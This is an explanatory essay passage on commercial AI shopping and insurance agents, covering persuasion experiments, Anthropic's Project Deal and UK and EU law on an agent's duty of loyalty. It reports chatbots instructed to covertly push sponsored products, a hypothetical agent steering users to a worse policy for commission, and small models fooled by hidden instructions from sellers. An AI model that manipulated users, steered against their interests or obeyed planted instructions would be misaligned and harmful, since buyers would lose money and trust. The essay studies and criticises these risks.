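Most of these experiments put a general AI model into a research browser, whereas Muse and Dots use their providers' own instructions, connections to sellers and memories of their users. Tests in an imitation shop can show that a model is easily misled, but not whether Meta or OpenAI favours sellers that pay. Finding that out would require tests on the live products, such as changing which company appears to own a shop.

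An imitation shop also lacks much of what protects buyers in a real one. Its brands have no history with the customer, and nobody returns a disappointing machine or complains about it. In a real shop, a person who has to approve a purchase might also reject it. But real sellers would keep adjusting to an agent's weaknesses, while most of these shops stayed the same. The agents' errors could therefore be larger or smaller outside the laboratory.

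### Chatbots that researchers told to sell

People are harder to simulate, so other researchers have tested persuasion on real participants. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose a book using either a search page or a chatbot. When the researchers told the chatbot to nudge people towards sponsored books, 61.2% of participants chose one. Substantially fewer did so when the search page or chatbot only listed those books first.

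In a second study, one group saw a "Sponsored" label and a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, while another talked to a chatbot instructed to hide what it was doing. The effect was smaller than 61.2% in both groups, but both still chose sponsored books substantially more often than people who saw only the favourable placement, so the label didn't cancel the effect of the sales talk. This is a reason to value OpenAI's promise to keep adverts out of ChatGPT's answers more than its promise to label them. Choosing a book is a low-stakes decision, though, and people might resist more when spending $700.

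Disclosure can still help if people learn something new from it. In an experiment with 1,500 participants, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people about a chatbot's intent to persuade them made the chatbot less persuasive. A label that only identified the chatbot as AI would have added little, since 98% of the people who saw no label already knew it was AI.

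The notice about intent was easier to miss than the AI label. Of the people who saw the notice before chatting, 79.1% remembered it, compared with 97.8% for the AI label. Memory is an imperfect measure, because 29.5% of the people who saw no label also reported seeing one. Users who leave routine purchases to an agent would be even harder to reach with a notice.

### Worse deals that people did not notice

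A provider can give some users a worse deal without taking money from sellers. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, and each agent had a $100 budget. The agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack, an office messaging service, without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

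Anthropic ran four versions of the market and honoured the deals from one of them. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead, and didn't know which model they had. People with Opus made about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, each about an eighth of the $20 average price. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when the seller's agent used Opus and $38 when it used Haiku.

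Participants rated the fairness of the deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Opus deals scored 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Participants also ranked their results from the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The group is too small to prove that people can't tell the difference, but participants could see the results they were comparing, which users of a real agent could not.

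Tougher instructions didn't make up for a weaker model. Sellers who asked their agents to bargain hard got higher prices mainly because they had set higher asking prices, and buyers who asked for hard bargaining didn't pay less. Most participants were satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. The participants were Anthropic staff trading with colleagues, so they were probably more enthusiastic about AI and easier to bargain with than most people. Anthropic also sells both models and benefits if customers believe the expensive one is worth its price.

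Still, the gap appeared in a market where nobody was trying to exploit the weaker agents. A user on a cheap plan might face a large retailer whose agent runs on a much stronger model. The same could happen to a subscriber whose provider passes some purchases to a cheaper model. In Project Deal, the difference was visible only because Anthropic had sold the same items twice.

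## Proposals for agents that answer to their users

A stronger model would avoid many of the mistakes that agents made in these experiments, but its provider would still have a financial interest in what it buys. Some reformers want to give users an agent that no platform or seller controls. Others would let companies keep running agents but give those companies a legal duty of loyalty to their users.

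Insurance is a good test of both ideas because people find out how good a policy is only after something goes wrong. LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* describes an agent that compares policies, negotiates and buys one at a price its user likes, but the user can't see whether a sponsor influenced the choice.

Suppose two home insurance policies each cost £300 a year. The customer pays the first £250 of any claim under the better policy and the first £1,000 under the worse one. The agent's provider earns a commission of £30 on the better policy and £90 on the worse one. Each year, one customer in twenty has a claim for more than £1,000. If the agent puts 100,000 users on the worse policy, the provider earns an extra £6 million, and 5,000 users lose £750 each, or £3.75 million in total. The other 95,000 lose nothing that year, so they have no reason to complain.

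### Agent advocates

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) compares intermediaries by whether they represent one side, whose interests they serve, and how far they set the terms on which the two sides deal. A lawyer represents one side, while today's platforms stand between buyers and sellers, serve themselves and set most of the terms. A "platform agent" would do the same as today's platforms, but would know its user far better. An "agent advocate" would represent only the user and run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. In the insurance example, nobody who controlled the agent would receive the £90.

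One of the proposal's three requirements is public access to computing power and to capable AI models that platforms don't own. A start-up could build an advocate on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, but Kapoor and colleagues think this is too fragile, since either company could change its strategy. They prefer open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But platforms release many of these, and the licences may forbid uses that take revenue from the platforms. Kapoor and colleagues therefore call on democratic governments to fund public models and make computing affordable, because for some time a good agent will probably need more computing power than a phone can provide.

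Advocates also need open standards for interoperability and safety. Each agent would carry credentials that describe its capabilities, its tools and what it may do, and that can be traced to a person or company responsible for it. Agents would deal with one another through open protocols. Their transactions would pass through clearinghouses, which are independent services that check for fraud, collusion and hidden instructions and offer redress. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that clearinghouses would become the new platforms, because each would do only one job. But they also compare clearinghouses to today's payment systems, in which a few card networks do roughly one job and have fought with merchants over fees for decades.

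The third requirement is market regulation. Competition authorities would stop platforms from blocking agents and might require them to offer authorised agents a direct connection. Users would also have a right to move their data. The ban on blocking would have prevented Amazon's block on Meta's Muse, which counts as a platform agent in this scheme. It would therefore help Meta as much as any advocate unless regulators could distinguish platform agents from advocates. A credential certifying an agent's loyalty to the user might help regulators make that distinction, if someone reliable issued it.

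A loyal agent can still choose badly. If an insurer fooled it with hidden instructions, as businesses did with small models in Microsoft's simulated market, the user would end up with a worse policy even though nobody had paid the agent's maker. A loyal agent prevents the harm from commissions but may leave its user with no company to claim against when it makes a mistake.

### Bringing one's own agent

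Shahidi and colleagues describe a "bring-your-own" agent, a less demanding idea than an agent advocate because the agent only has to work across different services. Someone who sends such an agent to five insurers' websites gets a comparison that no insurer has reason to offer through its own assistant. Sheldon Mills similarly warns, in a passage of his review for the UK's financial regulator quoted by Health & Protection, that applications controlled by a financial firm may have stronger incentives to steer people towards its own products.

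Users who bring their own agent to a website give up some things in return. Shahidi and colleagues point out that the website may slow down or restrict an outside agent, that the site's own agent has better data and tools, and that the user has to pay for set-up and computing. They also distinguish generalist agents from specialists. Someone could use one specialist for insurance and another agent for groceries, and would then lose less by replacing either. But a specialist financed by commissions could still sell its user the worse policy, even if the user brought it from outside.

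### The work of Consumer Reports

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, wants agents with a strong "duty of loyalty". Its paper *Building Consumer Agency* distinguishes agents that work "for you" from agents that work "on you", and argues that people will need legal, technical and design guarantees to get the first kind. It also imagines a "personal consumer advocate" for everyone, which could find patterns across many users and organise collective action. Consumer Reports is developing the idea with Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab in a project called Loyal Agents.

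Consumer Reports already runs a modest agent that answers to its users. Its app, Permission Slip, tells companies to delete a user's data or stop selling it, and California's privacy law obliges many companies to act on such requests. The task suits an agent because there is little doubt about what the user wants, whereas choosing insurance involves many more judgements.

Finding patterns across users would help most in the insurance example. One customer sees only one policy, but an organisation that could examine 10,000 purchases might notice that an agent chose the policy with the £90 commission suspiciously often. This would reveal the steering, but Consumer Reports could not order anyone to stop or pay compensation. Independence is also hard to finance. Consumer Reports earns commissions from shopping links on its website, though it keeps them separate from its ratings and spends the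 money on its non-profit work.

### What loyalty means in law

Lawyers, trustees and many brokers owe a duty of loyalty. Under the law of agency in Britain and America, someone who agrees to act for another person must put that person's interests first and keep that person's information confidential. The agent may not secretly work for the other side or profit from the role without informed consent.

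An agent that takes an undisclosed commission can have to hand all of it to the customer. Cedar Capital, a consultancy, negotiated the purchase of a Monte Carlo hotel for a group of investors and took €10 million from the seller without properly telling the investors. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the money belonged to them. Under this rule, a customer doesn't have to prove that they would have got a better deal elsewhere, which few users of an agent could prove.

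Making a provider hand over its commissions would also deter steering better than making it compensate users. If the insurance agent's provider repaid all 5,000 victims in full, it would spend £3.75 million and still be £2.25 million better off than if it had sold the better policy. If it had to hand over its commissions on the worse policy, it would lose £9 million and would have made more by selling the better one.

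A duty of loyalty doesn't ban commissions, because the user can consent to them. But consent has to be informed, so a general notice about commissions should not count. Before the purchase, the provider would have to tell the user, for example, that the insurance policy its agent recommends earns it £60 more than a better one at the same price. Hardly anyone would agree to that, so a properly enforced duty would mostly stop agents from recommending worse products to earn commission.

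Own-brand products create the same conflict. If the provider also sold insurance, it could leave its own policies out of the comparison, or it could include them, disclose the connection and judge them by the same criteria as other policies. Leaving them out is easier to check, but users might miss the best policy. If the provider included them, a regulator could check the comparison with the same ownership test as for self-preferencing.

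Users may also want something that is bad for them. Someone may ask for the cheapest insurance policy even though they couldn't pay £1,000 after a flood. Obeying may harm the user, but letting the agent overrule them gives its provider an excuse to ignore any instruction that costs it money. The agent could instead clearly explain the danger once before buying and then follow the user's instructions, as a good lawyer would.

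### Whether the duty would apply to an AI agent

Courts might not impose a duty of loyalty on the provider of an AI agent. In August 2025 the UK Supreme Court held that car dealers who arranged loans for customers while taking commission from the lenders owed those customers no such duty, because the dealers were plainly pursuing their own interest in selling cars. One customer still recovered the commission, which had made up 55% of the cost of his loan, because his relationship with the lender was unfair under consumer credit law.

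A company that offers to choose and buy on someone's behalf seems closer to a broker than to a car dealer. But it can deny that role in its terms, as OpenAI does when it says that ChatGPT is not a fiduciary. Legislation would settle the matter more reliably. In the United States, the Data Care Act, a bill first introduced in 2018, would make online services owe users a duty of loyalty in handling their data, but Congress has not passed it. A California law in force since January 2026 stops companies that develop or use AI from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it does not create a duty to put users first.

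### What consumer law already requires

General consumer law contains no duty of loyalty, but it prohibits much of what a disloyal agent might do. In March 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law in the UK, issued guidance for businesses called *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. Under the guidance, a business is as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another company built the agent. In one example, a business offers an agent that finds and recommends the cheapest deals. The business must disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers.

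The CMA's research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) discusses the risk that an agent is not a "faithful servant". It concludes that an agent that steers people against their economic interests is likely to break the law. In its case study, an agent switches its user's insurance and other services, and the risks include hidden incentives. The paper suggests disclosing those incentives, requiring confirmation before high-risk actions, keeping detailed logs and making clear who is liable when the agent exceeds its instructions.

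The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may be able to make it compensate customers. It no longer has to go to court first. But even a large fine deters a company only if it expects to be caught. If the insurance agent's provider put the chance of being caught at one in twenty, a £60 million fine would cost it £3 million on average, half of what it gained.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans companies from showing search results without disclosing that someone paid for a higher ranking. The legislators' notes on this rule give a higher commission per sale as an example of such a payment. The insurance case fits this rule closely, unless a court decided that an agent which buys one policy without showing a list has produced no "search results". Even then, the directive's more general ban on misleading omissions would probably apply. EU countries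 must also let harmed consumers claim compensation and, where appropriate, a lower price or the end of the contract. Under these rules, the provider should have to disclose the £90 commission but could still accept it.

Insurance law is stricter. Under the EU's Insurance Distribution Directive, which the UK copied into its own rules before leaving the EU, a distributor may not be paid in a way that could give it a reason to recommend one policy when it could offer another that suits the customer better. The directive also treats comparison websites as distributors if customers can buy a policy through them. As written, European law therefore already forbids the £60 difference in the example, as long as the agent's provider counts as a distributor.

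### Which providers need authorisation

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) addressed that condition in November 2026. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) covers technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Albu (2026) writes in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that a company may need authorisation if its agent gives financial advice or acts as an intermediary, even if the company calls itself a technology provider. The FCA's Consumer Duty would require an authorised provider to avoid causing foreseeable harm, and its customers could take complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free.

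In *The Mills Review*, Mills (2026) found that about 26% of people in the UK trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, but few realise that they would have no formal route to redress. Mills recommended that the FCA secure and adapt the boundary of what it regulates. A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, expects the FCA to review that boundary within three to six months of the July report, although only Parliament can move it.

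The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the FCA, the CMA and the UK's data protection and communications regulators. Its joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), explains how existing law applies to personal agents. Two weeks later the four regulators wrote to ministers about what they expect of companies launching agents. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes their complaint that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open". He also wants the government to decide how agents may use public services, rather than let the rules develop from how agents are used for shopping. Unlike a shopper, someone whose agent mishandles a benefit claim can't switch to another provider.

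### Cost and free services

Independent agents cost money, and many people will prefer a free one. At £15 a month, an independent agent costs £180 a year. The worse insurance policy costs its user an average of £37.50 a year (a one-in-twenty chance of losing £750). To pay for itself, an independent agent would have to prevent about five choices that bad each year, unless it also saved the user time or found better deals than the free agent. That is plausible for someone who delegates nearly everything, but not for someone who uses an agent twice a month.

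Kapoor and colleagues accept that platform agents will probably be more convenient, and that a company selling advocates would also be tempted to earn money from sellers later. They reply that advocates and platform agents are two ends of a range, and that moving part of the way towards advocates is still worthwhile. They also think new US legislation on AI is highly unlikely, and say people can build advocates without waiting for it. But their plan also depends on politics, because it needs governments to pay for models and regulators to open platforms.

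Public money could help people who can't or won't pay for their own agent. Mills recommends a public-interest AI service to improve people's ability to manage their money. It would earn no commission, but it would have to be accurate and would need steady funding to keep up with commercial agents. Citizens Advice's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* describes clients who acted on bad advice from chatbots, and others who refused to believe a human adviser when a chatbot disagreed. People may also refuse to believe a warning that their agent has chosen a poor policy.

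There is a good argument for leaving commissions alone. Only 30% of UK adults have life insurance or income protection, and according to Insurance News, the FCA thinks a personal agent could identify such gaps and prompt people to consider cover. People who would never pay for a loyal agent may be better off with a free one funded by commission, even if it sells them a mediocre policy. *AI regulatory framework needs evolution rather than replacing* (Simons, 2026) reports that the FCA isn't looking to ban commission.

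But an agent can be free to use without its provider earning more from the worse policy. If every insurer paid a flat £30 per sale, the provider would lose that reason to choose the worse policy, though it would still have a reason to sell people insurance they don't need.

### Enforcing loyalty

Few people would sue over £750, and most would never learn that they had a case. Enforcement would therefore fall mainly to regulators and to groups that can bring claims for many users at once. They would need the provider's records of which policies the agent considered, what the provider would have earned from each and why the agent rejected the others. The CMA already recommends detailed logs. Making them compulsory would cost small providers some money, but much less than training a model.

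A regulator can enforce loyalty without defining a user's best interest. People can reasonably disagree about whether a lower premium is worth a higher bill after a flood, and a court would struggle to name the one correct policy. It could much more easily decide whether the agent would have made the same choice if both policies had paid the provider £30. A duty limited to that question would catch the insurance agent, but it would not help a user whose agent had misread the policy.
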